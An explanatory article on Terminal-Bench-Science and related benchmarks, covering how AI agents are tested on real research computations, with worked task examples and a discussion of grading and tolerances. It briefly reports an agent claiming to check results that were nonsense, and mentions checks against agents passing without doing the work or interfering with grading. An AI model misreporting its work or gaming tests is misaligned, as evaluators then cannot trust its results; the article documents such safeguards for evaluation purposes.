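# Terminal-Based Science Benchmarks for AI Agents: What They Measure and How Fast Scores Are Rising

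## From science exam questions to work in a terminal

Terminal-based science benchmarks test how well artificial intelligence (AI) systems do the computational part of scientific research. In each task, an AI system gets a computer, real data and a job from a scientist's own work, such as estimating a quantity from measurements, running a simulation or reconstructing an image. The system works by typing commands, and when it stops, programs check the files it produced. The main benchmark of this kind is Terminal-Bench-Science, whose first release, in August 2026, has 70 tasks. It grew out of science exams for language models, some of which have become too easy for the strongest models, and Terminal-Bench, a test of general computer work.

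### Models, agents and terminals

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of writing, that takes in text and produces text. On its own, it can answer a question but cannot open a file. An agent is a language model that runs commands, reads the results and continues until it decides the job is done. It needs a harness, the software that connects the model to the computer and manages its tools and memory. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two widely used harnesses. The computer is a terminal environment, an isolated machine that holds the data and software for a task and is controlled by typed commands. *Terminal Agents*, a survey of the field by Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), defines a terminal agent as one that makes most of its progress by running commands, reading their text output and acting on a machine that keeps its state from one command to the next.

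Terminals suit language models because, as the Terminal-Bench team points out, they work in text, give fine control over a computer, are easy to isolate from anything sensitive, and are what many engineers already use.

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with a method of marking, that researchers use to compare models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reproduces the instruction for one of the first Terminal-Bench tasks on its page *Terminal-Bench*. The agent receives a data file from a Raman instrument, which shines light on a material and records the spectrum that scatters back. The material is graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The agent has to fit two peaks in the spectrum, the G peak and the 2D peak, and write the position, width, height and baseline of each to a file named results.json. A competent agent would print the first lines of the data, write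 a short script that fits a curve to each peak, run it, look at the numbers and save them. The file that the agent must deliver is called the artifact, and hidden tests, which are programs the agent cannot see, then check it.

When the Terminal-Bench team tried this task in 2025 with Terminus, its own deliberately simple harness, the agent failed. Raman spectra usually come in wavenumbers (inverse centimetres), but the file gave wavelengths in nanometres. The agent misread the data and looked for the peaks at the positions they would have in wavenumbers. The fit ran without error but returned nonsense, such as negative heights and extremely wide peaks, and the agent still maintained that it was checking the results. A physicist would probably have caught the mistake from the axis.

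The same model can do better or worse in a different harness, which is why Epoch AI lists scores for pairs of model and harness. For its *FrontierHarness Eval*, Runta, a company that sells computing environments for agents, ran one model, Kimi K3, on identical software tasks in twelve harness configurations. The pass rate ranged from 50.0% to 66.7%. Each configuration had 30 trials, so the best and worst differed by five passes, and some of that difference may be luck.

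### Exam questions

The science tests that developers quoted most often in the early 2020s resembled university exams. The best known still in use is GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry designed so that a web search would not answer them. According to *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), experts in the relevant field get about 65% right, and non-experts get about 34% even with web access.

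Developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a leaderboard from a company that evaluates models, explains that these questions were selected because expert validators answered each one correctly and at most one of three non-experts did. One question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and asks which of four energy differences would let an observer tell the states apart. By the uncertainty principle, a state with lifetime τ has an energy spread of about ħ/τ, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For the shorter-lived state, this is roughly 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts. Only one option, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is larger, so it is the answer. The hard part is knowing which principle applies, because the rest is one line of arithmetic. A blind guess has a one in four chance of being correct.

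The best models now score close to the maximum on this test. On the Vals AI leaderboard, OpenAI's scores rose from 30.6% with GPT-3.5 to 53.8% with a late-2024 version of GPT-4o, 73.2% with o1 and 85.6% with GPT-5. By 1 September 2026 the ten best models scored between 93.2% and 95.5%, a spread of fewer than five questions. Vals AI had by then stopped running the test on new models because it was saturated, meaning that the best scores were so high that the test no longer separated strong models. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released that month, reports 96.0% for Astra and between 92.6% and 95.3% for five other recent models. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, an independent run, reports 96.3% for Astra.

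Similar scores on GPQA Diamond don't show that these models are equally good at science. Five of the models in OpenAI's comparison also have scores on Terminal-Bench-Science, and those scores span more than 40 points, although the same models are within 3.4 points of one another on GPQA Diamond.

One response to saturation was a harder exam. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) created *Humanity's Last Exam* because leading models already scored above 90% on MMLU, an older and very popular test of academic knowledge. The new exam has 2,500 questions from dozens of subjects, some with images, and mixes multiple choice with short answers that a program can match exactly. The organisers first tried each question on the leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly, which partly explains the low scores at launch.

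*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* records that every reported score on this exam was still below 30% in mid-2025. By September 2026, four models in OpenAI's comparison scored between 57.2% and 65.0%. Those models had tools, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the upward trend is clear enough.

Humanity's Last Exam still separates strong models, but Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a high score would suggest expert-level ability only on closed-ended academic questions. Someone has already found the answer to such a question and worded the problem so that only one answer fits, which isn't the case for a researcher starting with a folder of measurements.

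### Short scientific programs

*SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) came closer to research by requiring working code. It has 80 problems from 16 subfields of science, drawn mainly from scripts that scientists had written for their own use, and divided into 338 subproblems. For each subproblem, the model writes one Python function from a description of its inputs and outputs. The functions must work together to solve the main problem. Some tests compare the output with a reference solution, and others check whether the result is scientifically correct. For example, a simulation of the two-dimensional Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, must show a phase transition at the temperature that theory predicts (kT/J of about 2.269).

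In July 2024, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed 26.0% of the subproblems and solved 4.6% of the main problems in the most realistic setting, where it had no background notes and had to build on its own earlier functions. With notes from the scientists, the best result on main problems was 12.3%.

Two years later, the strongest models each solved around 60% of subproblems and seemed to have stopped improving. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) audited all 65 problems in the test set and traced most of the plateau to flaws in the benchmark. They found 263 defects, 192 of which caused the grader to reject correct work. For example, one problem called for a standard matrix factorisation in which the choice of a sign is a convention. The instructions didn't specify which sign to use, but the answer key accepted only one.

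Hu and colleagues corrected the problems and ran twelve models on both versions. Accuracy rose from 45–60% to 84–98% on subproblems and from 9–27% to 69–92% on main problems. These runs included the background notes. Without the notes, three of the models solved 52–66% of the corrected main problems, so the harder setting still leaves some room for improvement. None of these figures are directly comparable to the 4.6% from 2024, because the later runs let models build on reference code for the earlier steps.

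The audit also matters for newer benchmarks. Of the defects that caused correct answers to be rejected, 78% could be noticed only with specialist knowledge of physics or mathematics. A hard scientific test can therefore understate what models can do for a long time, because few people are well placed to notice its defects.

In SciCode, humans also do much of the planning. A scientist has already divided the problem into steps and specified each function's inputs and outputs. This leaves little room for the error in the Raman task, which was misunderstanding what the data file contained.

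### Terminal-Bench

With Terminal-Bench, the agent also has to plan the work, because each task states an objective and leaves the agent to work out the steps. The first release, dated 19 May 2025 in Terminal-Bench's *News*, had 80 tasks that people wrote and checked by hand. They ranged from building a Linux kernel and configuring networks to data analysis and scientific jobs such as the Raman fit. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists four parts of a task: a written instruction, an environment, a set of tests, and a reference solution that demonstrates one valid approach. The best score in May 2025 was 43.2%, from Claude 4 Opus (Terminal-Bench, 2025).

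Terminal-Bench 2.0 replaced the first version in November 2025, after less than six months. Merrill and Shaw (2025) explained in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* that agents were improving and some of the original tasks were unreliable. One task required downloading a YouTube video, and a solution that worked one day could fail the next because YouTube kept changing its defences against bots. Version 2.0 had 89 tasks and went through much more checking, but the team still had to repair 28 of them in May 2026. Terminal-Bench (2026) reported that the largest gain from the repairs was 12.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, even though the model had not changed.

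By then the scores were also getting closer together. On the repaired version, 2.1, Claude Fable 5 reached 83.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 78.9%. On version 3.0, released in 2026 with 74 harder tasks, the same two models scored 33.8% and 21.1%, so the gap between them grew from 4.9 to 12.7 points. The Terminal-Bench team presented this wider gap as one of the new version's main gains.

Version 4.0 was out by 28 August 2026, when Snorkel AI, a data company that sponsors the project, published the post *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026). This version is mostly a repair of 3.0. The Terminal-Bench team removed eight tasks (two because the latest models solved them every time), fixed 19 others and set the same eight-hour limit for every attempt. The team now raises the first digit of the version number whenever a change requires rerunning the agents, so a higher number no longer means a harder test,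 and scores from different versions do not form a single series.

### The science version

In early March 2026, Dillmann (2026) announced in *Terminal-Bench-Science* that work on a science version had begun and invited practising scientists to contribute tasks. The project scheduled its open call for contributions for the second quarter of the year. Snorkel AI publicised the call in *Terminal-Bench Science* on 27 May, with a deadline of 17 August for finished tasks. Version 0.1 appeared in August.

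In the call, the Terminal-Bench team argued that existing science benchmarks tested textbook knowledge or abstract abilities such as forming hypotheses, and that none measured whether an AI system could carry out a research workflow from start to finish. A workflow is the chain of computational steps that takes a researcher from data or a model to a result. The first claim is unfair to SciCode, whose problems came from scientists' everyday scripts. The second is stronger, because SciCode gives the model steps that a human has already laid out. The team also said its aim was for scientists to supply tasks that AI companies would optimise their models against, leading to better research tools.

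Stanford University and the Laude Institute, a nonprofit that supports computer science research, host the project, and Stanford researchers lead it. The tasks come from scientists at many institutions. The Terminal-Bench team counts 376 people in 22 countries who proposed, built or reviewed them. Several language model developers, including Anthropic, Google and Moonshot AI, donated credits for the evaluations.

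The team's stated goal is an assistant that takes over demanding and time-consuming computation while scientists define the questions, form the hypotheses and interpret the results. The benchmark therefore tests scientific reasoning only in the sense of choosing and carrying out a method that gets a correct result from evidence. It doesn't test the ability to come up with the question.

Even within that boundary, the tests measure reasoning only through results. In the Raman task, they check eight numbers in a file. An agent that noticed the units were nanometres and converted them would pass, and so would an agent that tried one setting after another until it got the right values. Failures are just as hard to interpret from the score alone, because a physics mistake, a misnamed field in the file and a faulty test of the kind Hu and colleagues found in SciCode all produce the same score.

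## What the tasks ask an agent to do

Version 0.1 of Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks in five areas: 19 in the life sciences, 17 in the physical sciences, 8 in the Earth sciences, 17 in the mathematical sciences and 9 in engineering. All 70 are public, in the collection Terminal-Bench Science on Harbor Hub, a site from which researchers can download benchmarks and run them. Terminal-Bench also gives a count by subfield:

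| Area | Tasks | Subfields |
|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 19 | Biology 8, medicine and health 6, neuroscience 4, ecology and evolution 1 |
| Physical sciences | 17 | Astronomy and cosmology 6, physics 5, materials science 4, chemistry 2 |
| Earth sciences | 8 | Geoscience 5, atmosphere and climate 1, ocean and marine science 1, environment and sustainability 1 |
| Mathematical sciences | 17 | Applied mathematics and scientific computing 6, operations research and optimisation 5, formal mathematics 3, statistics 3 |
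| Engineering sciences | 9 | Mechanical and aerospace 5, electrical and computer 2, chemical and process 1, civil and structural 1 |

Dillmann announced the project with a target of more than 100 tasks from the natural sciences, mathematics and computing. The first release has fewer tasks than that but also covers engineering. Six of the 20 subfields have only one task each, and chemistry has two, fewer than formal mathematics. The mix depends on which scientists offered tasks and which tasks passed review, and it doesn't reflect how much research goes on in each field. The mathematical sciences count for more than eight times as much as chemistry in the overall score.

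The Terminal-Bench team lists twelve kinds of work. Some, such as classification, optimisation and fitting models to data, are familiar from any data-heavy job. Statistical inference means estimating a quantity from noisy data, along with its uncertainty. In a simulation, a scientist chooses the starting quantities and computes what would follow from them. In an inverse problem, the agent instead sees the effects and has to work back to the cause. Image reconstruction is often an inverse problem, because a scanner records signals rather than pictures, and software has to find the picture that would have produced them. Calibration means correcting an instrument's readings to match a known standard. Theorem proving differs from the other kinds of work because the agent has to write a mathematical proof that a computer can check line by line.

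Snorkel AI's page about the benchmark describes eight of its tasks, each in a sentence or less, and they are quite specialised. One chemistry task involves RDKit, an open-source chemistry library. The agent has to write code that generates conformers, the three-dimensional shapes a molecule can take as its parts rotate around their bonds. These shapes must satisfy given distances, angles and signed torsions, which specify the amount and direction of twist around a bond. A molecule and its mirror image have the same distances between atoms, so a method that uses only distances can return the mirror image, with every twist in the wrong direction.

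A biology task asks the agent to rank models that make predictions from DNA sequences by how well they will work on unfamiliar sequence families and in other cell types. Testing the models on the labelled examples can give a misleading ranking, because a model can do well by remembering its training sequences if the examples include close relatives of them. The agent also has to produce calibrated probabilities, so about 70% of the examples it gives a 70% chance of being positive should be positive.

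The leaderboard on the same page lists pass rates, token counts and costs, but not why a run failed. Readers have to look at the science of each task to see where an agent might go wrong.

### Gravitational waves from the early universe

The cosmic microwave background (CMB) is light that has travelled freely since the universe was about 380,000 years old and now reaches telescopes from every direction as microwaves. The light is slightly polarised, meaning that its waves vibrate more along one direction than along others. Cosmologists split the polarisation pattern into E-modes and swirling B-modes. Many theories of the first moments of the universe predict gravitational waves that would have left a faint B-mode pattern. The tensor-to-scalar ratio, r, measures the strength of these waves relative to the density variations that later grew into galaxies.

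One of the six astronomy tasks has three parts. The agent has to recover the B-mode spectra and the limits they place on r. It also has to find the fault in a model of a second, "blinded" set of spectra, whose true values it can't see, and extend the model so that the fault no longer biases the cosmology.

A power spectrum shows how strong a pattern is at each angular size. A cross-spectrum does this for the pattern shared by two maps, usually made at different frequencies. The sky is the same in both maps but the noise is different, so the noise tends to cancel when the agent multiplies one map by the other. The agent also has to allow for the telescope's blur and for any sky missing from the maps. The edges of a partial map make some of the E-mode pattern look like B-modes, and because E-modes are much stronger, even a small fraction of them can hide the real B-mode signal. An agent that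 calls a standard function written for the full sky would therefore get a plausible but wrong spectrum.

The next difficulty is that dust in the Milky Way also emits polarised microwaves, including B-modes. Telescopes observe at several frequencies to separate the dust from the CMB, since dust gets brighter at higher frequencies while the CMB has the same strength at every frequency in the units cosmologists normally use. A simple model assumes that the dust pattern at one frequency is a fainter copy of the pattern at another, but this isn't quite true if the dust's properties vary across the sky.

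An example with invented numbers shows why a small error of this kind matters. Suppose there are no gravitational waves, and an agent has two maps containing only dust. The dust power is 10,000 in the high-frequency map and 25 in the low-frequency map. If the second pattern were an exact copy of the first, 20 times fainter, the cross-spectrum would be 500. Because the patterns differ slightly, it is 475. The simple model has three unknowns, namely the dust power D in the high-frequency map, the dimming factor f and the CMB power c, and they must satisfy three equations:

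D + c = 10,000

fD + c = 475

f²D + c = 25

In the solution, f is about 0.047 and c is about 2.7. The model fits all three measurements perfectly, but it includes a false CMB signal that makes up more than a tenth of the power in the low-frequency map.

A third frequency would expose the problem. Three maps give six spectra, one for each map and one for each pair, while the model has four unknowns, so it no longer fits the spectra automatically. The pattern of any mismatch is a clue to the fault. The right extension here is one extra parameter for how much the dust pattern changes between frequencies. The agent could test it by simulating skies with a known r and checking that the extended model recovers that value on average.

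The actual task may contain a different fault, but an agent could fail in similar ways. It might stop as soon as the fit looks good, although a good fit can hide a biased r, as it does here. Or it might add so many parameters that the bias disappears but the uncertainty becomes too large for the result to be useful.

### Lakes on the Greenland ice sheet

One task asks the agent to sort 40 meltwater lakes on the surface of the Greenland ice sheet by how they drained, using a season of satellite images and a written expert protocol. The description closely matches a dataset that Rines, Lai and colleagues released in June with *A benchmark deep learning dataset for the classification of supraglacial lake drainage* (2026). Ching-Yao Lai is also one of the benchmark's scientific advisers, so the task probably uses these data.

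The route that the water takes matters because water that reaches the bottom of the ice sheet reduces friction there, and the ice above then flows faster. Water that runs across the surface into another lake has no such immediate effect. The protocol has five classes:

| Class | What happens to the water | Rule for difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| No drainage | It stays in the lake all summer | Any outlet stream, however small, rules this class out |
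| Hydrofracture | It forces a crack through the whole thickness of the ice and disappears within hours or days | Fast drainage inside the lake's own basin counts even if no crack is visible |
| Moulin drainage | It falls down a moulin, a vertical shaft in the ice | The moulin must be visible in the image |
| Lateral drainage | A stream carries it away across the surface | This class applies if the stream leaves the image or ends in another lake |
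| Crevasse drainage | It runs into a field of existing cracks | This class applies even if a new crack empties the lake suddenly |

Each lake in the dataset has its own file with 153 daily frames, from 1 May to 30 September. A frame covers a square about five kilometres wide at 10 metres per pixel, in six bands of visible and infrared light. The file also contains a cloud mask, outlines of the water and a daily estimate of how much of the lake's area remains water. Forty files take up about 5 gigabytes on disk but more than 40 gigabytes uncompressed, so an agent that loads them all at once could run out of memory. The published files include the expert's label, which anyone building a task from them would have to remove. An agent with web access might still find the labels in the public archive.

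An agent would probably start with the daily water area, since a script can easily handle one number per day. Most earlier research also classified the lakes this way. Plotting the area over time shows when a lake drained and how fast, but often doesn't reveal the process. Rines and colleagues point out that a hydrofracture and a lateral drainage can both cause a sharp drop in a single day. To tell them apart, the agent has to turn the data into pictures and look at them, or write code that finds streams and cracks.

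Suppose a lake with no outlet stream empties in three days, and a moulin then appears in the empty basin. The protocol classifies this as hydrofracture rather than moulin drainage, because the crack may well have opened the moulin. If the same thing happens in a crevasse field, the label is crevasse drainage. If a stream instead carries the water to a second lake, which then drains down a moulin, the first lake still counts as lateral drainage.

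Some of these rules are conventions rather than physics. For example, Rines and colleagues classify doubtful cases as hydrofracture partly so that researchers don't undercount it. A glaciologist who ignored the protocol and reasoned from first principles would misclassify some lakes. An agent that skims the protocol and relies on what it already knows about ice would probably fail, so the task tests careful reading as well as image interpretation.

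The images are also hard to read. A crack may be only a few metres wide, less than one pixel, and clouds can hide it on the few days when it would show. The cloud mask sometimes mistakes bright ice for cloud. An inlet stream looks much like an outlet stream in a single image, so the labellers checked whether the lake was rising or falling and which way the stream narrowed. The outline of the water depends on the threshold chosen. Rines and colleagues count a pixel as water if (blue − red)/(blue + red) is above 0.3, where blue and red are the brightness in those two bands. Earlier studies used 0.15 and 0.5. A patch of slush with a blue value of 0.6 and a red value of 0.4 scores 0.2, so it counts as water only at the 0.15 threshold.

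Experts often disagree about these lakes. Three people labelled the same 200 lakes, and all three gave the same answer for 145 of them. Each pair agreed on 80% to 83% of the lakes, and the moulin class led to the most disagreement. Rines and colleagues also trained a small neural network on the 2019 lakes and tested it on the 2018 lakes. It classified 48% of them correctly and was particularly poor at recognising moulins.

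If the 40 lakes were a random sample, a second expert would disagree with the answer key on about seven or eight of them. A fair test would have to allow for that many errors or use only lakes on which the experts agreed. The task is hard for an agent because of the judgement it requires rather than the amount of work. The labellers needed about two minutes per lake, so a trained person could do the whole task in an hour and a half.

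### Immune cells around a tumour

In one of the six medical tasks, the agent has to measure where immune cells are in tissue from a group of patients with melanoma, a skin cancer, and compare the patients who responded to an anti-PD-1 drug with those who didn't. Anti-PD-1 drugs treat melanoma by blocking a protein that restrains immune cells. Only some patients respond, and one possible reason is that the immune cells may gather around a tumour without getting inside it.

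The images come from imaging mass cytometry. Technicians stain a thin slice of tissue with antibodies, each of which sticks to one protein and carries its own metal. A laser then vaporises the slice spot by spot while a detector counts the metals. The result is like a photograph with dozens of colour channels instead of three. For example, *Multiplexed imaging mass cytometry reveals distinct tumor-immune microenvironments linked to immunotherapy responses* (Xiao, Guo and colleagues, 2022) measured 35 proteins in tumours from 26 patients, producing 158 images with 662,266 cells. The task may use different patients, but the data would look much the same.

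The agent first has to identify each cell's type. It has segmentation masks, which are images that mark the pixels belonging to each cell, and it can average each protein's signal over those pixels. A cell with the proteins CD3 and CD8 is a CD8 T cell, a type that can kill tumour cells. A cell with CD4 and FOXP3 is a regulatory T cell, which restrains other immune cells. It is difficult to decide how much signal counts as having a protein, because some images are brighter than others and a single cut-off would find too many T cells in one image and too few in the next. To correct for this, Xiao and colleagues estimated the background noise for each protein and rescaled the images to match. Signal can also spill over between cells that touch, making a tumour cell look partly like the T cell next to it. This happens most where immune cells and tumour cells meet, which is the region the task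 is about.

Next, the agent has to outline the tumour in each image. Tumour cells don't form a solid block, so the agent must decide how close together they need to be to count as one region, which gaps to fill and what to do with stray cells. Each choice moves the border, which changes all the distances.

The distances have a sign, for instance negative inside the tumour and positive outside. If one tumour has T cells at −30, −20 and −10 micrometres and another has them at 10, 20 and 30, the average distance without the sign is 20 micrometres in both. With the sign, the averages are −20 and 20, which distinguishes a tumour that immune cells have entered from one where they remain outside. An agent that took the simpler approach of measuring the distance to the nearest tumour cell would lose this information.

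Human researchers also often make mistakes in the last step, comparing the two groups of patients. With hundreds of thousands of cells, almost any difference looks statistically significant if the agent treats every cell as an independent observation. But cells from one patient resemble each other, so a study of 26 patients is still small, however many cells it includes. Xiao and colleagues made some of their comparisons between images, with several images per patient, which has a milder form of the same weakness.

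The answer also depends on who counts as a responder and which part of the tumour is examined. Xiao and colleagues counted patients whose disease had stabilised as responders, whereas many studies count only those whose tumours shrank. They found that responders had more lymphocytes (the group that includes T cells) at the edge of the tumour, but not in its core. An agent that pooled images from both regions could miss that difference.

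### A crack in a structure

In the engineering example, the agent has to locate the crack in a real object by combining inspection measurements with results from a digital twin, a computer model of the object. The model was made with ABAQUS, a commercial program for finite-element analysis, which divides an object into many small pieces and calculates how they move together under a load.

This is an inverse problem. The model can predict what the instruments would measure for a crack at any location, and the agent has to find the location whose predicted measurements match the actual ones. A typical approach is to try many positions and depths and choose the pair with the smallest total squared error.

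Inspectors can use strain, sound waves or vibration, and vibration is the simplest to illustrate. If a beam rests on a support at each end and is free to turn there, a small crack makes it more flexible at one point, which lowers its natural frequencies. The nth frequency falls by a fraction proportional to sin²(nπx/L), where x is the crack's position and L is the beam's length. A deeper crack increases all the drops by the same factor, so the ratio between them depends only on the crack's position. The second frequency's drop divided by the first's is 4cos²(πx/L).

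If the first frequency falls by 1% and the second by 2%, the ratio is 2, so cos²(πx/L) is one half. The crack could then be a quarter or three quarters of the way along the beam, because the beam is symmetrical and both positions produce the same two measurements. An optimisation program would return whichever position it reached first, with an excellent fit. The agent has to notice the symmetry and look for another measurement that distinguishes the two positions.

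The model can also be slightly wrong. If a loose support lowers the second frequency by another half a percent, the ratio becomes 2.5 and the estimated position moves from 0.25 to 0.21 of the length. That is a 4-centimetre error on a one-metre beam, yet the fit is as good as before. As in the dust example, a flaw in the model shows up as a change in the quantity of interest. The usual safeguard is to adjust the twin to match any measurements taken before the object cracked, and only then look for damage. An agent that assumes the supplied model is correct would skip this step.

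### What the benchmark leaves out

In all these tasks, someone has already chosen the question and collected the data. Dillmann's call for contributions deliberately ruled out open-ended work, such as generating hypotheses or reviewing literature, partly because tasks had to produce concrete outputs that a program could check, such as numbers, files or statistical fits. Dillmann also wanted a reliable assistant that leaves creative work to scientists. Terminal-Bench's announcement of the first release also listed validating results and communicating findings as work that should stay with scientists.

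One reason is practical. This kind of benchmark needs checkable outputs, and a program can compare an estimated crack position with the true one but can't decide whether a hypothesis deserves two years of someone's time. The other reason, the wish for an assistant, is a view about what AI should do, and the companies that build the models don't have to share it. Neither reason implies that models are bad at the excluded work, and the benchmark provides no evidence either way.

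The tasks include no laboratory or field work because an agent in a terminal can only use a computer. Such work was a large part of the melanoma study. Xiao and colleagues had to obtain the patients' consent, prepare and test the antibodies, and stain and scan the tissue. They started with 55 samples and discarded 29 that didn't meet the requirements for imaging. An agent that begins with finished images and cell outlines does none of this work and doesn't have to decide which samples to trust.

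The lake task leaves out the less visible work of designing the classification. Earlier researchers had mostly sorted lakes by how fast they drained. Rines and colleagues decided that the route the water took mattered more, defined five classes, and wrote rules that several people could apply. Those decisions were probably the most original part of the project, but the agent receives them in the protocol.

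The wording of a task can also give away part of the solution. The agent in the cosmology task knows from the start that the model has a fault, while a cosmologist with a good fit and an interesting value of r would have to suspect one first. The agent in the engineering task knows that there is a crack, while a real inspector often has to decide whether there is any damage and worry about false alarms. Still, the tasks don't exclude hypotheses entirely. To repair the cosmological model, an agent has to propose a possible explanation for the misfit and test it, although within limits that someone else has set.

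Other groups have started to build tests for some of the missing parts. *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) uses the Terminal-Bench task format to test whether agents can decide which experiments to run, which Terminal-Bench-Science doesn't measure. In most science benchmarks, the data are fixed before the agent starts, so the agent never has to decide, as scientists constantly do, whether to analyse the data it has or measure something else. In the crack example, it would be sensible to take another measurement when two positions are equally good, but an agent with a fixed set of files can't do that.

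*SciWorkBench* (2026) argues more broadly that existing benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench-Science, mainly measure whether an agent completes a task, often with curated inputs and in a predefined environment. It proposes to test decisions about raw or imperfect data instead. The point about curated inputs is fair, since the lake images, for example, would arrive already aligned and cropped, but the agent would still have to decide how to handle clouds, missing days and cracks too narrow to see. The criticism applies more strongly to conclusions, because an agent could measure every distance in the melanoma images correctly without knowing whether the difference between the two groups is large enough to help a doctor choose a treatment.

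## How tasks are chosen and answers graded

Contributors proposed 920 tasks for Terminal-Bench-Science, and 70 reached the first release. The call for contributions set three conditions. Tasks had to come from real scientific research, preferably the contributor's own. They had to produce concrete outputs that a program could check. They also had to be hard enough that the best agents couldn't yet solve them reliably. The target was for frontier models (the most capable available at the time) to complete only 10–20% of the tasks at release. The best model in August completed 30%.

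### From proposal to release

A contributor with an idea for a task, such as the one on Greenland lakes, first submits a form describing it, which the organisers post publicly. A language model then scores the proposal against a rubric, a written list of criteria. According to Dillmann, human reviewers use this assessment when they decide whether to approve it. One reviewer checks that the instructions are clear and the scope is sensible. A senior reviewer considers whether the task is realistic and whether the tests will match the instructions. Reviewers approved 464 proposals, about half of those submitted.

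The glaciologist then builds the task, including its hidden tests and reference solution, and submits it to the project's public code repository as a pull request, a proposed addition that others can inspect and comment on. Contributors opened 386 pull requests.

Automated checks first look for faults in the task's structure, environment and test code. Dillmann's team then makes three kinds of trial run, one with a frontier agent that attempts the task normally, one with the reference solution, and one with an agent that tries to pass without doing the work. After more trials, specialists in the field assess the science, technical reviewers inspect the construction and tests, and a reviewer the project calls a bar raiser makes a final quality check.

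Only 18% of the pull requests, or 7.6% of the original proposals, became tasks in version 0.1. Terminal-Bench attributes this to the difficulty of writing tasks that are interesting to scientists, hard for agents and precise enough to grade. That is probably the main reason, but some of the other 316 pull requests may not have been finished in time, since work on version 0.2 was already under way with an October deadline.

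The difficulty condition creates a problem for reviewers because it tends to let broken tasks through. A task with a faulty test looks hard because agents keep failing it. Contributors also have a reason to hope that agents fail, since they become co-authors of the benchmark's paper if the project accepts their task. The condition also keeps the first scores low by design, which matters for judging their later rise.

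Reviewers therefore need to find out why an agent failed. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) recommends running an agent five times and looking for what the failures have in common. In one case, GPT-5 got stuck in a text editor it couldn't operate, which is a weakness but doesn't show how well the model knows the task's subject. Scale AI, a data company that contributed more tasks to Terminal-Bench 3.0 than any other organisation, reports in a post about that version that reviewers kept a task only when failures came from a real gap in ability. Scale AI sells tasks of this kind, so it isn't a neutral judge of how well the filter worked.

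### From finished files to a pass or a fail

Each task's author lists in advance the files that the agent must deliver. For the lakes, this might be one table with 40 rows, each giving a lake and its class. When the agent stops, the software that runs the trial copies the listed files from the agent's computer to a second isolated computer, which contains the hidden tests. One test might check that the table exists and has 40 rows, and another that enough of the classes are correct. The tests must be deterministic, so the same files always get the same result. The trial passes or fails as a whole.

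Harbor (2026), the team behind the software that runs the trials, introduced the second computer in May as an option for task authors. Using a second computer makes it harder for an agent to interfere with its own grading, and the tests can use software or memory that the agent didn't have. But the tests can inspect only what the software copied, so they can't check a program that the agent left running. This matters little in most scientific tasks, where the result is a file.

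The tests also ignore what the agent wrote about its own work. A grader reading the Raman agent's messages, for example, might have believed its claim to be checking its results.

Because the software keeps the delivered files, the team can repair a faulty test and regrade old trials without paying for new ones. In Terminal-Bench's version numbers, a change to the second digit means old files need regrading, and a change to the third means old results remain valid.

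The hidden tests are not on the agent's computer, but anyone can read them in the public repository. Terminal-Bench 3.0, the general benchmark, gives agents internet access and tells them not to look for solutions. Its organisers call this instruction "surprisingly effective", but later removed two tasks because solutions had become public.

### How close is close enough

An exact match is too strict for many scientific answers, because two sound analyses of the same data rarely agree to the last decimal place. So the task author has to choose a tolerance, the largest error that still passes.

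A test that Bercovich wrote for an early Terminal-Bench task combines exact and approximate checks. The agent had to install Windows XP on a simulated computer and leave it at the login screen. The test searched the virtual disk for the digital fingerprints of 12 system files, which had to match exactly because a system file is either correct or not. It also compared a screenshot with reference pictures of the login screen and required at least an 85% match. Requiring an exact match would probably have failed good installations over a few pixels, while a very low threshold could have accepted the wrong screen. Choosing 85% rather than 80% or 90% looks like a judgement call. The task was never added to the official set because it took too long to run.

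For another task, Bercovich measured how much results varied before choosing a threshold. The agent had to train word2vec, a program that turns each word into a list of numbers so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. If training goes well, taking the numbers for "queen", subtracting those for "woman" and adding those for "man" should give a result close to "king". Training involves chance, so Bercovich ran the task 25 times, and "king" ranked anywhere from 1st to 40th among the nearest words. Requiring first place would have failed some sound runs, while accepting any rank up to 75 passed them all. But "king" is usually close to "queen" before any arithmetic, so a generous limit might also pass a model that had never learned the relationship. Bercovich never found a satisfactory version of the test.

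The crack task can show the same trade-off with invented numbers. In the earlier example, an agent that overlooked a loose support placed the crack about 4 centimetres from its true position on a one-metre beam. Suppose that sound analyses scatter around the true position with a standard deviation of 1.5 centimetres, and that analyses with the mistake scatter just as much around the wrong one:

| Tolerance | Sound analyses that pass | Flawed analyses that pass |
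|---|---|---|
| ±3 cm | 95% | 25% |
| ±5 cm | 99.9% | 75% |

No tolerance separates the two groups completely. The author could reduce the overlap by asking for more results, such as the depth of the crack or its position in several beams. But every extra requirement gives a sound analysis another chance to fail. If a correct fit of the Raman spectrum had a 95% chance of meeting each of eight independent tolerances, it would meet all eight only 66% of the time.

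### What a reference solution proves

When the reference solution passes, it shows that the environment works, the tests run, and at least one set of files can pass them. Abundant AI's *Task Criteria*, a guide for people who write terminal tasks, adds a second check in which an agent does nothing and must fail the tests. If that agent passes, the tests might pass any agent.

Together, these checks leave most wrong answers untested. Turing, a data company that worked on Terminal-Bench 3.0, also lists "near-miss analysis", a test of whether almost-right answers fail as they should. In the crack task, an obvious near miss is the mirror-image position at the other end of the beam.

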